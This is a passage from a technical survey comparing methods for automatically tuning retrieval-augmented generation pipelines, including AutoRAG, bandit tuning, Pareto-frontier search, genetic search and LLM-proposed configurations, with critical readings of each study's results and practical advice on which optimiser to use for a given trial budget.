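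The prompt-making figures are an LLM judge's grades, one of the four metrics that AutoRAG averages at that node. The other four nodes use context precision. GPT-4 Turbo labels every retrieved passage relevant or irrelevant, and the score for a question is the average of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant passage. If the relevant passages are at ranks 1 and 3, precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the score is 0.83. If they are at ranks 2 and 3, the score is 0.58. The formula doesn't include passages that the retriever missed, so a retriever that returns one relevant passage at rank 1 and misses four others scores 1, the maximum.

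The scores aren't comparable from one row to the next, because the number of passages changes. AutoRAG scored the top 10 for retrieval, the top 15 after adding neighbours and the top 5 after reranking. The pipeline without a reranker kept the same passages in the same order, but its score rose from 0.700 at the previous node to 0.771 because the cut-off changed.

Comparisons within a row are more useful. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.649 and beat vector search (embeddings alone) by a wide margin, so anyone using the usual embedding-only pipeline on these papers would have gained a lot from trying BM25. The best hybrid scored even higher. After seeing BM25 win, Kim and colleagues set its weight to 0.7 by hand in two of the hybrids, including the best one, and did not search over the weights.

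Three of the eight rerankers scored below the pipeline without one. The best reranker scored 0.838 and took 1.91 seconds, while the runner-up scored 0.830 and took 0.29 seconds. Most people running a chatbot would choose the runner-up, but the slower one was selected because Kim and colleagues recorded the times without using them in the selection.

They also offer reasons for some of the results, but these don't fit together very well. They suggest that query expansion failed because the questions did not need several steps to answer, but that one reranker did poorly because a question may need knowledge from several passages. Both explanations may be true of different questions, but the experiment tested neither.

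Kim and colleagues acknowledge two larger problems. First, the retrieval metric is expensive. The 22 modules at the first four nodes required nearly 20,000 passage labels from GPT-4 Turbo, if it labelled every passage afresh, and because of this cost they tried only a few settings for hybrid retrieval. Second, they did not measure how much AutoRAG improves a pipeline compared with other methods. They did not run the 1,008 combinations either, so nobody knows how close the chosen one came to the best. Some choices were also very close. For example, the scores of the two prompt-making modules differed by hardly more than the scores of two runs of the same configuration.

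### How a greedy choice goes wrong

Strand, Jakob and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AutoRAG*, give a simple example of two settings that depend on each other. Small chunks hold less text each, so a pipeline that uses them has to fetch more of them to collect the same evidence. Suppose the true accuracies for two chunk sizes and two retrieval depths are these (the figures are invented):

| | Fetch 3 chunks | Fetch 12 chunks |
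|---|---|---|
| 1,024-token chunks | 70% | 66% |
| 256-token chunks | 58% | 78% |

The best pipeline fetches 12 small chunks. These give the LLM the same 3,072 tokens as three large chunks would, but from more places. A greedy search that starts with chunk size must first fix the depth (the number of chunks fetched), say at three. At that depth, large chunks score 70% and small ones 58%, so the search keeps the large chunks. It then tries them at a depth of 12, gets 66%, and returns to three, ending at 70% without ever testing small chunks at a depth of 12.

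A second pass over the same settings wouldn't help. Starting from large chunks and a depth of three, changing either setting alone makes the results worse, so the search is stuck unless it changes both together. If the default depth had been 12, the same procedure would have found the best pipeline on its first pass. The result of a greedy search can therefore depend on a default that nobody considered.

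An even greedier method is to choose every part by reputation, without running any trials. Strand and colleagues built a pipeline this way, picking the top-rated option for each part, mostly from public model rankings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia articles, an LLM judge marked 70.2% of its answers correct, compared with 77.4% for random search with 30 trials. The gap was much larger on questions about a collection of news articles, where the top-rated parts scored 54.4% and random search scored 70.6%. Interactions between the parts may not explain all of the difference, because public rankings may measure the wrong skills for the job.

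### AutoRAG-HP and tuning a live system

*AutoRAG-HP* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) keeps tuning a system while people are using it. The tuner has to learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without giving too many of them bad answers. Despite the name, it is not a version of AutoRAG, which was published four months later and solves a different problem.

Fu and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each arm is a setting, such as fetching three chunks. Pulling it means answering a few questions with that setting and observing a reward. The tuner picks the arm with the highest value of

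$$Q(a) + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the average reward of arm *a* so far, *N*(*a*) is how often the tuner has pulled it, *t* is the number of pulls in total and α sets how much to explore. Say that after 20 pulls the tuner has fetched three chunks 16 times, with an average reward of 0.50, and five chunks four times, with an average of 0.40. With α at 1 the values are 0.93 and 1.27, so it tries five chunks again. Its average is lower, but four pulls are too few to rule it out.

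An ordinary bandit needs one arm for every combination. Fu and colleagues tuned the number of chunks (five values), how much of the retrieved text to keep after compression (five values) and the embedding model (three), which makes 75 arms. In their two-level version, a top-level bandit picks which hyperparameter to change, and a lower-level bandit for that hyperparameter picks its value, while the other two stay as they were. This takes 16 arms across four bandits. The tuner therefore changes one hyperparameter at a time, much as a greedy search does, though it can return to any of them later.

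The reward combines accuracy with the length of the prompt:

$$\text{reward} = w \cdot \text{accuracy} - (1-w)\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{maximum tokens}}$$

A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. To test the tuner, Fu and colleagues first ran all 75 combinations on 350 questions, which took 26,250 calls to the LLM. They then gave the tuner 6,000 calls and checked how many of the true top five combinations were in its own top five. It found 84% of them on one dataset and 72% on the other when *w* was 0.1, so that cost dominated, but only 60% and 30% when *w* was 0.9.

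The good results are for the less interesting problem. When *w* is 0.1, a right answer adds only 0.2 more to the reward than a wrong one, while the token term can change it by 0.9. The search is then mostly looking for short prompts, and tokens can be counted without an LLM. The poor results are also less bad than they look, because many combinations were almost equally accurate, so choosing the sixth best loses little accuracy. On the 25-combination version of the task, with accuracy and cost weighted equally, the two-level bandit did worse than the average of the four methods compared, which included random search.

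Fu and colleagues also tested replacing the LLM, which every operator of these systems has to do, by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 halfway through a run. A tuner that kept its old reward estimates found good settings for the new model faster than one that started over. But all the feedback in these experiments came from datasets with known answers, whereas real users press feedback buttons rarely and for many different reasons.

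### syftr's frontier of accuracy and cost

Fu and colleagues concede that the right value of *w* is hard to know in advance. A search can avoid setting *w* by returning a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one objective without doing worse on another, and letting the user choose from it.

*syftr* (Conway, Dey and colleagues, 2025) searches a space of about 10²³ pipelines to optimize accuracy and cost. This space is a tree that starts with a choice between a plain retrieval pipeline and four kinds of agent, in which an LLM decides what to look up and when. The next level covers components such as the LLM, embedding model and retriever, and the level below covers the hyperparameters for each choice, such as chunk sizes from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

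The optimiser is a multi-objective form of TPE. Ordinary TPE sorts trials by score, but with two objectives there is no single order. This version instead favours trials on or near the frontier and, among those, the ones that add most to its hypervolume. For two objectives, the hypervolume is the area of the region that the frontier beats, down to some worst acceptable point. A configuration that fills a gap in the frontier adds much more area than one close to an existing point.

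A typical study aims for about 500 successful trials among 10²³ possible pipelines, so where the search starts matters. Most studies ran 100 random pipelines and 46 standard ones before TPE chose any. The standard ones ensure that common designs are tried. Conway and colleagues also tested starting with the best pipelines from searches on other datasets, grouping similar ones together and picking a varied selection. On HotpotQA this worked better than starting with either random or standard pipelines.

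The table shows eight pipelines from a frontier that syftr found for questions about music. Conway and colleagues then replaced the small LLMs in these pipelines with larger ones and changed nothing else. Costs are per 1,000 questions:

| Pipeline | Cost, small LLMs | Accuracy | Cost, large LLMs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | $0.10 | 41.1% | $0.51 | 71.4% |
| Critique agent | $0.12 | 50.0% | $29.93 | 90.6% |
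| Plain | $0.20 | 55.8% | $3.21 | 67.6% |
| ReAct agent | $0.26 | 58.8% | $50.66 | 73.5% |
| Plain | $0.39 | 67.6% | $6.59 | 73.5% |
| Plain | $0.74 | 70.5% | $12.13 | 85.2% |
| Plain | $4.55 | 73.5% | $73.00 | 91.1% |
| Plain | $7.17 | 82.3% | $119.50 | 85.2% |

With small LLMs, each row of the table costs more and scores higher than the one above it, as on any frontier, but the cost of each added point varies widely. Going from $0.39 to $0.74 adds three points, and going from $0.74 to $4.55 adds another three. The set had only 34 questions, so three points is one question.

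The right-hand columns show the interaction problem. The critique agent scored 32 points below the most accurate pipeline when both used small LLMs, but with large LLMs it scores higher at a quarter of the cost, which takes the other pipeline off the frontier. A search that chose the pipeline's structure before the LLM would have discarded the critique agent. The exact margins are uncertain with so few questions, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

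In their main results, Conway and colleagues compare syftr with the default pipeline of LlamaIndex, a popular library for building these systems. On average over the datasets, syftr found pipelines that were 6% more accurate at the same cost, or 37% cheaper at the same accuracy. With no limit on cost, they were 25% more accurate. Conway and colleagues also report that some pipelines on the frontier were about nine times cheaper than the most accurate ones and kept most of the accuracy. Plain pipelines made up 88% of the frontier, so agents were seldom worth their extra cost. A search over agents alone, on questions about company filings, cost more than $2,000, and the most accurate pipelines it found cost nearly $10 per question.

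Conway and colleagues, who wrote syftr, all work for DataRobot, which sells software for building AI systems, and the way they measured accuracy favours their tool. They report accuracy on the same questions that the search used to choose its pipelines. They had reserved a held-out set for each dataset but did not report results on it. On 49 questions about company filings, syftr reached 77.6%, against 65.3% for Microsoft's Azure Assistant and 59.2% for Amazon Q. The two commercial products answered the questions once with default settings, while syftr's score came from the best of many pipelines tried on those questions. Tuning to the dataset probably does help, but the true margin over Azure Assistant must be smaller than 12 points. The claim about cost is safer, since a pipeline's price per question doesn't depend much on which questions it gets.

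The syftr studies cost from about $125 to $2,300 each, even though the program abandons a trial once it looks unlikely to reach the frontier.

### More than two objectives

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, searched for a frontier over four objectives: cost, latency (the time a user waits), safety and alignment. The last two are narrower than they sound. "Safety" is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support, and "alignment" is how helpful the answer is. Both scores come from software made by Trustwise, the company where Barker and three co-authors work.

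Their optimiser uses Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes, in a version that allows for noisy scores. It ran 50 trials. The first 20 came from Sobol sampling, which spreads points over the search space more evenly than random draws. For the remaining 30, the optimiser chose the configuration with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. After the first 20 trials, it clearly outperformed Sobol sampling and random search.

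On questions about a 1,000-page accounting handbook, the best configuration for each objective was:

| Optimised for | Safety | Alignment | Cost per million questions | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.1 | 61.3 | $585 | 12.4 s |
| Alignment | 87.8 | 62.0 | $410 | 11.7 s |
| Cost | 81.6 | 56.8 | $91 | 12.8 s |
| Latency | 80.1 | 54.8 | $145 | 7.3 s |

No configuration here is best on every measure. The safest costs six times as much as the cheapest, and whether the extra 16 points of safety are worth that depends on who reads the answers. A bank that explains insurance policies to customers, for example, would readily pay for them.

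A single setting can be hard to interpret without the others. Barker and colleagues write that configurations tuned for latency use small chunks, yet the fastest one here uses chunks of 1,024 tokens, the largest size in any of the four. The reason is probably its reranking threshold, which is set to the maximum of 1.00. A chunk has to exceed the threshold to reach the LLM, and if none does, the pipeline passes on only the best one. So this configuration retrieves three large chunks but probably sends only one to the LLM.

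The test sets were small, with 20 held-out questions for accounting and 43 for medicine. The procedure also uses the results on these questions to choose the final configuration, so they no longer provide an independent check.

The price and speed of a pipeline depend on its settings and on the hardware and software that serve it. *RAG-Stack* (2026) includes the hardware and software in the search. It predicts how fast a candidate will run under different system set-ups, so it doesn't have to deploy them all. Its hypervolume was on average 52.5% higher than that of the strongest competing method on one benchmark and 153.2% higher on another.

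### Genetic search in RAGSmith

*RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) goes back to a single score but searches whole pipelines. Kartal, Kose and colleagues argue against AutoRAG's method because a retriever that does well with one reranker may do badly with another, so components chosen separately may not work well together. Their search space has nine groups of techniques and 46,080 possible pipelines.

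A genetic search scores a population of configurations, gives the better ones more chance to become parents, and builds new configurations by combining modules from two parents. It sometimes also changes a module at random. Two modules that work well together tend to be passed on together, even if neither is the best of its kind. A pair such as small chunks and deep retrieval can therefore survive, provided it appears in the population.

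For each of six subjects, such as law and medicine, RAGSmith tried about 100 pipelines, or 0.2% of the space, on 100 questions. The resulting pipelines beat a basic one by 3.8% on average, with a range from 1.2% to 6.9%, which is a modest gain for 100 trials. The comparison is weak evidence for genetic search, because the basic pipeline involved no search and 100 random draws would have a 99% chance of including one from the best 5% of the space. The score also combines retrieval metrics with grades for the answers, so part of the gain may not reflect better answers.

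In all six subjects, the winning pipeline used embedding-based retrieval and a final step in which the LLM criticises and revises its own answer. None of the winners compressed the passages, and their reranker and query expansion varied by subject. In AutoRAG's test on AI papers, however, embeddings alone did worst of seven retrieval options. Query decomposition did worst among the expansion modules in that test, yet it appears in 81% of the pipelines on syftr's frontiers. The studies used different models, documents and scores, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to copy a winning pipeline from someone else's paper.

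### Alternating between retriever and generator

In *CDS4RAG*, Chen and Chen (2026) return to AutoRAG's idea of scoring retrieval separately, and fix its main weakness by making more than one pass. A full trial in their setting can take up to 30 minutes, and they found that evaluating the retriever often takes only about half as long as evaluating the generator. They also found that better retrieval usually goes with better answers, so it makes sense to do much of the searching on the retriever.

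Each cycle has two stages:

1. The search tries retriever settings, spread out by Sobol sampling, and scores only the passages. It stops as soon as one is good enough and freezes the best.
2. With those passages fixed, it runs ten trials of generator settings and scores the answers. About a quarter of the ten reuse settings that did well in earlier cycles, another quarter are random, and an ordinary optimiser such as TPE picks the rest.

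Then the next cycle begins with a new search for a retriever. When the budget runs out, the program returns the best pair found in any cycle.

"Good enough" has a precise meaning. In cycle *t*, the first stage ends when a retriever's score reaches

$$\frac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{median}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{t+2}\,P_{\text{best}} + \frac{t}{t+2}\,P_{95}\right)$$

where the median is over the current cycle, and the best score and the 95th percentile are over all cycles so far. With a median of 0.40, a best score of 0.70 and a 95th percentile of 0.64, the bar in the first cycle is 0.54, well short of the best. This is deliberate. AutoRAG takes the top-scoring retriever and has to live with it. Here, each cycle can hand the generator a different decent retriever, and one that ranks third on passages may turn out to give the best answers.

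The first stage varies all the retriever's settings together, which avoids the kind of problem that a greedy search has with chunk size and depth. However, the retrieval score favours short chunks, even when they cut the answer in half. The score is the share of distinct words in a retrieved chunk that also occur in the reference passage. A 20-word fragment of the reference therefore scores 1, while a chunk that contains the whole 100-word reference and 100 other words scores 0.5. Chen and Chen chose this strict measure to keep irrelevant text away from the LLM.

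In their tests on four benchmarks with two LLMs, wrapping an ordinary optimiser in these cycles improved it in 21 of 24 cases. The method also beat the specialised tools they compared it with in every case, with answer quality up to 1.54 times as high.

### Using the reasons for failure

All these optimisers, including TPE and genetic search, learn only from a configuration's score and record nothing about the questions it got wrong. Strand and colleagues' program checks, for each failed question, whether the retrieved chunks included the text that contains the answer. If they didn't, retrieval failed, which calls for a different embedding model or a greater retrieval depth. If they did, the fault lies with the later steps, which calls for a better LLM or less clutter in the prompt.

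After each trial, an LLM called the Diagnoser summarizes this evidence in a short report. A second LLM, the Proposer, chooses what to run next based on the report, the list of earlier configurations and a table of model rankings and prices. The table gives the Proposer information about each LLM's price and strength before the first trial, whereas TPE has to run trials to get it.

Strand and colleagues compared this with random search and with the same kind of multi-objective TPE that syftr uses. Every method had 30 trials, and they repeated each search ten times. The figures are the percentage of held-out questions that an LLM judge marked correct:

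| Optimiser | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.4 | 27.0 | 70.6 |
| TPE | 78.4 | 30.1 | 72.4 |
| LLM without diagnosis or model table | 81.9 | 29.8 | 78.0 |
| Full Agentic AutoRAG | 82.5 | 33.0 | 79.0 |

On two of the three datasets, most of the gain over TPE comes from letting an LLM propose the configurations. The diagnosis and the table of models together add about a point on those two datasets and more on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four separate facts. Strand and colleagues removed both parts at once, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the diagnosis, which was supposed to be the main idea, or from the table.

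The price table probably matters more when cost is an objective. On a collection of medical documents, the full system reached a median accuracy of 77%. The best TPE search, which started from the results of 30 extra random trials, reached 71.5% and cost nearly twice as much per question. However, these results are from 30 trials, and syftr normally runs several hundred, which would give TPE more time to catch up.

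## Which optimiser finds a good retrieval pipeline in few trials

A fair comparison of optimisers gives each one the same search space and number of trials, and repeats every search several times because one search can do well by chance. Ideally it also runs every configuration to show how good the best one is. Several studies that ran such comparisons for retrieval pipelines disagree about TPE, random search and language models, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the search.

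### Ten trials against a full grid

Orbach and colleagues ran all 162 configurations of their search space on five datasets, so they knew the best possible result in advance. The choice of configuration mattered a good deal. On the product documentation, for instance, the worst configuration scored 0.52 with the LLM judge and the best scored 0.76. The researchers then gave five optimisers ten trials each and repeated every search ten times. After each trial, they took the configuration with the best development score so far and scored it on held-out questions.

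About ten trials were enough to match the full grid on held-out questions, whatever the dataset or metric. TPE did about as well as random search. It had little chance to do better, because its first five trials were random and only the other five could use earlier results.

"Match" is only approximate here. On the biomedical dataset, fewer than 5% of the configurations scored near the top, so ten random trials would include one only about 40% of the time. Many searches must therefore have ended on a slightly worse pipeline, but the difference is too small to detect with 150 held-out questions (30 on the two smallest datasets), and most users would not notice it.

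The other three optimisers were greedy and tuned one setting at a time, much as AutoRAG does. They differed in the order in which they tuned the settings and in how they scored the early ones. The best order started with the generator (the LLM that writes the answer), followed by the embedding model, chunk size, overlap and number of chunks. On the easiest dataset, the search that used this order could reach a top configuration in three trials, one for each generator. The two searches that followed the order of the pipeline needed more trials.

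This is because the choice of generator affected scores the most. Over the full grid, on questions about AI papers, configurations with Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.53 with the LLM judge, compared with 0.45 for Mistral Nemo and 0.43 for Granite 3.1 8B. No other setting moved the average by more than about 0.02. The best generator depends on the metric. A search in pipeline order spends roughly its first six trials on the embedding model, chunk size and overlap, all with the generator it started with, which two times out of three is not the best one. AutoRAG's published experiment did not include the generator in the search.

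The dominance of the generator also explains why random search did well. With three generators, ten random trials have a 98% chance of trying the best one at least once, and after that the remaining settings make little difference. The dataset with the printing-press question was an exception. The choice of embedding model moved its average by 0.04 and the choice of generator by 0.06, so a search had to get both right, and the optimisers took longer.

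Starting with the generator also reduces indexing, because the first three trials can share one index. A search in pipeline order builds a new index for every trial until it has settled the retrieval settings. To save money, one of the pipeline-order searches scored those early trials on retrieval alone, without calling the LLM, but its score counted any chunk from the right document as a success, even if the chunk did not contain the answer.

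### Thirteen optimisers and no clear winner

*RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 optimisers on seven datasets of 100 questions each. Each optimiser ran three searches per dataset, with 30 trials per search. The settings covered query rewriting, chunking, retrieval, reranking and pruning, in which an LLM cuts irrelevant text from the retrieved passages. These settings allowed more than 100,000 text pipelines, but every pipeline used the same small LLM, Qwen3-4B, so the search left out the choice of LLM, which mattered most for Orbach and colleagues. The objective was the average of four measures of word overlap between the pipeline's answer and a reference answer.

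These are the optimisers that won a dataset or had one of the best average ranks (1 is best and 13 is worst):

| Optimiser | How it picks the next configuration | Average rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Tunes one setting at a time and holds the rest fixed | 4.6 | None |
| Regularised evolution | Mutates good configurations and retires the oldest | 4.9 | Qasper |
| TPE | Compares where good and bad configurations lie | 5.1 | None |
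| Random search | Draws at random | 5.6 | ScienceQA |
| Greedy search | Makes whichever single change helps most | 5.7 | HotpotQA, TriviaQA |
| GRPO | Learns which choices to favour by comparing configurations within a group | 6.3 | SQuAD v2 |
| Simulated annealing | Makes small changes and sometimes accepts a worse score | 6.9 | MultiField |
| Cross-entropy method | Shifts its random draws towards the best configurations | 7.4 | MS MARCO |

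Six optimisers shared the wins on the seven datasets. Coordinate descent won on none of them but had the best average rank, 4.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best optimiser depends on the task, but luck would produce similar results. If all 13 optimisers were equally good, the best average rank over seven datasets would typically be about 4.6 too. The worst ranks are harder to explain by chance. Iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a good configuration and improves it again, averaged 10.6, and a bandit method similar to the one in AutoRAG-HP averaged 11.4. So the experiment gives some reason to avoid those two, but hardly any to prefer coordinate descent over TPE or random search.

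Scores vary a lot between runs of the same optimiser. TPE's three searches on HotpotQA ended at 0.400, 0.257 and 0.419, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst optimisers' averages on that dataset (0.417 and 0.307). Random search won on ScienceQA because of one of its three runs. The other two scored 0.310, the same as coordinate descent.

### Eleven out of twelve

*RAISE* also includes a separate test on HotpotQA, where 11 of the 12 other methods beat random search in 20 trials. In the main experiment, with 30 trials on the same dataset, five of the 12 did worse than random search. The results conflict mainly because the two tests define "random search" differently, though the extra trials could also help random search catch up.

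The 20-trial test compares the best configuration each optimiser found with the average score of random trials, which was 0.066. But people who run a random search also keep the best configuration it finds. The best of random search's 20 trials scored 0.113, so random search itself would pass this test by a wide margin.

When each optimiser's best score is compared with 0.113, only six of the 12 come out ahead, as many as a coin toss would predict:

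| Optimiser | Best score in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, Reinforce++ | 0.125 |
| Bandit (UCB) | 0.121 |
| Greedy search | 0.119 |
| GRPO | 0.118 |
| Coordinate descent | 0.115 |
| Random search | 0.113 |
| Regularised evolution | 0.110 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.107 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.103 |
| TPE | 0.098 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.093 |
| Iterated local search | 0.044 |

The top two methods both use reinforcement learning and got identical results on every metric, so they probably found the same pipeline. Each optimiser ran only once in this test. The bandit came third here but last in the main experiment on the same dataset. The top two methods' lead over random search disappears under an LLM judge, which marked 54% of the answers correct for all three.

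The scores also differ between the two tests by far more than ten extra trials can explain, so something besides the budget must have changed. Random search's best score was 0.113 in one test and averaged 0.353 in the other. The 20-trial test is therefore weak evidence about which optimiser to use, but it does show that almost any search is better than picking one configuration at random.

### Language models that propose the next pipeline

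The search by Strand and colleagues alternates between an LLM that diagnoses each trial's failures and one that proposes the next configuration. A retrieval counts as successful only if the retrieved chunks contain every passage needed for the answer. The diagnosing LLM does not see earlier configurations or their costs, and it does not recommend changes. The proposing LLM carries a short plan from one trial to the next.

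Strand and colleagues scored each trial on 100 questions and the chosen configuration on 300 held-out ones. Most of the full system's lead over random search and TPE appeared early. The table gives the percentage of held-out answers that an LLM judge marked correct, with the standard deviation over ten searches:

| Optimiser | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE, 30 trials plus 30 earlier random ones | 78.6 ± 5.7 | 30.1 ± 3.9 | 73.1 ± 4.5 |
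| LLM alone, 30 trials | 81.9 ± 2.5 | 29.8 ± 2.4 | 78.0 ± 2.1 |
| Full system, first 10 trials | 81.7 ± 1.4 | 30.3 ± 3.0 | 77.3 ± 2.1 |
| Full system, first 20 trials | 83.5 ± 1.3 | 32.6 ± 3.0 | 78.3 ± 2.6 |
| Full system, 30 trials | 82.5 ± 1.5 | 33.0 ± 2.5 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |

After ten trials, the full system had matched or beaten a TPE search that used 60. It was also more consistent on HotpotQA, which matters because most users will run a search only once. At one standard deviation below their respective averages, a TPE search ends at about 73% and a search with the full system ends at 81%.

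The "LLM alone" row shows the system without the diagnosis or the table of models. This version achieved about 85% of the full system's gain over ordinary 30-trial TPE on HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, and the remaining difference is within the noise. On MuSiQue it did no better than TPE, so the full system's improvement there came from the diagnosis, the table or both.

Strand and colleagues did not check their judge against human graders, and any bias in it affects these results. Two simpler scores provide a partial check. On exact match, which requires the answer to be the same as the reference, the full system beat 30-trial TPE by 5.1 points on HotpotQA and 6.5 on MultiHop-RAG, so the gains there don't depend on the judge. On MuSiQue, the lead shrinks from 2.9 points with the judge to 0.3 with exact match and 0.8 with token F1, which gives credit for partly matching words. The evidence that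 diagnosis helps is therefore weaker than the evidence for letting an LLM choose.

The LLM calls that guide the search cost less than 80 cents per run. The 30-trial search still cost more than TPE, because the LLM tended to try stronger and more expensive generators. Stopping after ten trials cost between $1.48 and $2.92, about the same as 30 trials of random search or TPE. The LLM-guided search also embedded far less text, since it soon settled on a few embedding models and reused their indexes.

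### A tree search over retrieval settings

*IRAH* (Cardei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also has an LLM propose configurations, but stores the scored ones as nodes in a tree. To choose where to continue, the program adds each branch's average score to a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, as AutoRAG-HP does with its arms. The LLM then proposes changes to the chosen configuration and, after seeing the results, writes a short note on what seems to have helped or hurt. Later proposals draw on these notes.

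The search has two phases. In the first, the LLM may change the embedding model, chunking method and reranker, along with rough values for the numeric parameters. In the second, it keeps the best structure and adjusts only the numeric parameters. Decisions that require a new index therefore come first, but the second phase can't correct a poor choice of structure.

A warm start can shorten the first phase. Cardei and colleagues had run 36 configurations on 11 other datasets and trained a small model to predict which configurations would suit a new dataset. Their search starts from the model's top three suggestions. They gave TPE the same three configurations so that the comparison would test the search itself.

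All the searches had 50 trials and three runs, except for a single grid search over 108 configurations. The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents get closer to the top of the first ten results. These are the averages on held-out questions:

| Optimiser | Scientific claims | Finance | Statistics forum | Code search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 0.732 | 0.441 | 0.360 | 0.335 | 0.467 |
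| TPE, cold start | 0.716 | 0.484 | 0.363 | 0.318 | 0.470 |
| Tree search, cold start | 0.727 | 0.484 | 0.354 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| TPE, warm start | 0.718 | 0.466 | 0.368 | 0.342 | 0.473 |
| Tree search, warm start | 0.737 | 0.496 | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

With the warm start, tree search won on two datasets and TPE won on the other two. Without it, tree search was slightly behind on average. These gaps are small for held-out sets of 60 to 130 questions. Tree search's lead of 0.019 on scientific claims is equivalent to changing one question's score from about 0 to 1. Its lead on finance is equivalent to nearly four such changes, and TPE's leads on the other two datasets to about one each.

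Cardei and colleagues did not test random search, so the results can't show whether either method was worth its complexity. The LLM did not reliably save time. With the warm start, tree search took 3.4 hours on scientific claims and TPE took 5.6, but on finance tree search took 74 hours and TPE took 45.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Search space | Generators to choose from | Budget per search | Outcome |
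|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbach and colleagues | 162 | 3 | 10 trials | TPE equals random search, and generator-first greedy search is fastest |
| Chen and colleagues | Over 100,000 | 1 | 30 trials | No clear winner |
| Strand and colleagues | Very large, partly continuous | 35 | 30 trials | An LLM beats TPE and random search |
| Cardei and colleagues | Retrieval settings only | None | 50 trials | An LLM and TPE are about level |
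| Chen and Chen | At least 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1 hour | Alternating between retriever and generator beats searching them together |

The number of models to choose from is probably the biggest reason the results differ. Ten random trials almost always include the best of three generators. With 35 generators, even 30 random trials miss any given one 42% of the time, and TPE can't predict much about a model it has tried once or never. An LLM starts with some information about which models are strong, so it can skip most of the list. The tree search covered only three embedding models, three rerankers and no generator, so this information was of little use there. That fits its failure to beat TPE from a cold start.

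The size of the search space matters less than it seems, because some settings hardly affect the score. Three of the 12 settings that Chen and Chen searched are the embedding model's temperature, repeat penalty and top-k. These normally control how a model samples text, which an embedding model doesn't do, so they probably have no effect. A setting with no effect can multiply the number of configurations by a hundred without making a good one harder for random search to find, but it can still mislead an optimiser that fits a model to a few noisy scores.

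Splitting the search into separate stages for the retriever and the generator did help in that space. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, TPE averaged 0.639 when it tuned everything together and 0.734 when it tuned only the generator's settings in each cycle. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.145 to 0.037. The best version of the method scored 0.418 on held-out questions, averaged over two datasets and two LLMs, while random search, ordinary greedy search and two specialised tools scored between 0.331 and 0.385.

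*Beyond Grid Search* (Afzal, Zheng and Matthes, 2026) compares Bayesian optimisation of the whole pipeline with optimisation of one component at a time. Cardei and colleagues cite it, along with AutoRAG-HP and Chen and Chen's method, as evidence that searching by component can help. This doesn't contradict the case against AutoRAG's single pass, because Chen and Chen's method returns to the retriever in every cycle.

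Chen and colleagues found another sign that a smaller search can be better. On one set of long documents, fixing the chunk size slightly improved the results of a 20-trial search, presumably because it left more trials for the settings that mattered. But fixing the number of retrieved chunks there caused the largest drop in performance of any change they tested. Simplifying a search therefore requires some idea of which settings can be fixed without hurting the results.

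A larger budget should favour methods that learn from earlier trials, but how many trials they need depends on the search space. TPE gained less than a point on each of Strand and colleagues' datasets from 30 extra random trials. With so many models, even 60 trials give few results for each model. When there are few questions and each search is run only three times, as in *RAISE*, differences of a few points between good optimisers are mostly noise.

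### What to use with 10, 30 or several hundred trials

With ten trials, a good approach is to start with a sensible default pipeline and change only the generator at first. Public rankings and prices can narrow the list to three or four candidates, but the final choice should depend on trial results, since Strand and colleagues' pipeline of top-rated parts did worse than random search. The remaining trials should go to the embedding model, then to chunk size and the number of chunks together, because those two depend on each other. With Optuna's default settings, TPE is the same as random search at this budget. If the generator is already fixed, random search is a reasonable choice.

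With 30 trials, the choice of optimiser depends mainly on how many models are in the search. If there are dozens, an LLM is a good choice for proposing configurations, provided it is given an up-to-date list of models and prices, since its own knowledge will be out of date. Most of the gain may already be there after ten trials, so the results are worth checking then. If the list is short, coordinate descent is simple and did as well as anything in *RAISE*. Running it from two or three different starting points reduces the risk of getting stuck. Random search is nearly as good and finishes sooner if the trials can run in parallel.

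With several hundred trials, TPE is a good choice, or its multi-objective form if cost matters as well as accuracy. A good starting set mixes standard pipelines, random ones and a few that an LLM suggests. The evidence is less direct, since none of the comparisons here with a fixed number of trials went beyond 50. It comes partly from model tuning, where TPE clearly beat random search over a day of five-minute trials, mainly by learning to avoid configurations that crashed. A retrieval search in which many configurations fail or time out should benefit in the same way. If nearly all configurations run and score about the same, TPE may do little better than random search even after several hundred trials.

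## Searching over prompts and multi-step workflows

The retrieval searches so far mostly chose from lists of known values, and AutoRAG treated the prompt as another list, with two entries. But a prompt can be any text, so the options can't all be listed. There is also no useful measure of distance between two prompts, since adding "answer in one word" changes only a few characters but could change every answer. TPE can only choose among options it is given, so something else must write the prompts.

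Neural network training can search a huge space because gradients show how to change each internal number to reduce the loss. Prompt search has no such gradients, because words are discrete and commercial LLMs usually return only text. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) points out that in systems with several LLM steps, the score also covers only the final result, so it doesn't show which step's prompt was at fault. Most current methods have an LLM write the candidate prompts, and they differ mainly in the information they give it beforehand.

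Below, a run means passing one question through the whole system once, so a trial of one prompt on 50 questions takes 50 runs.
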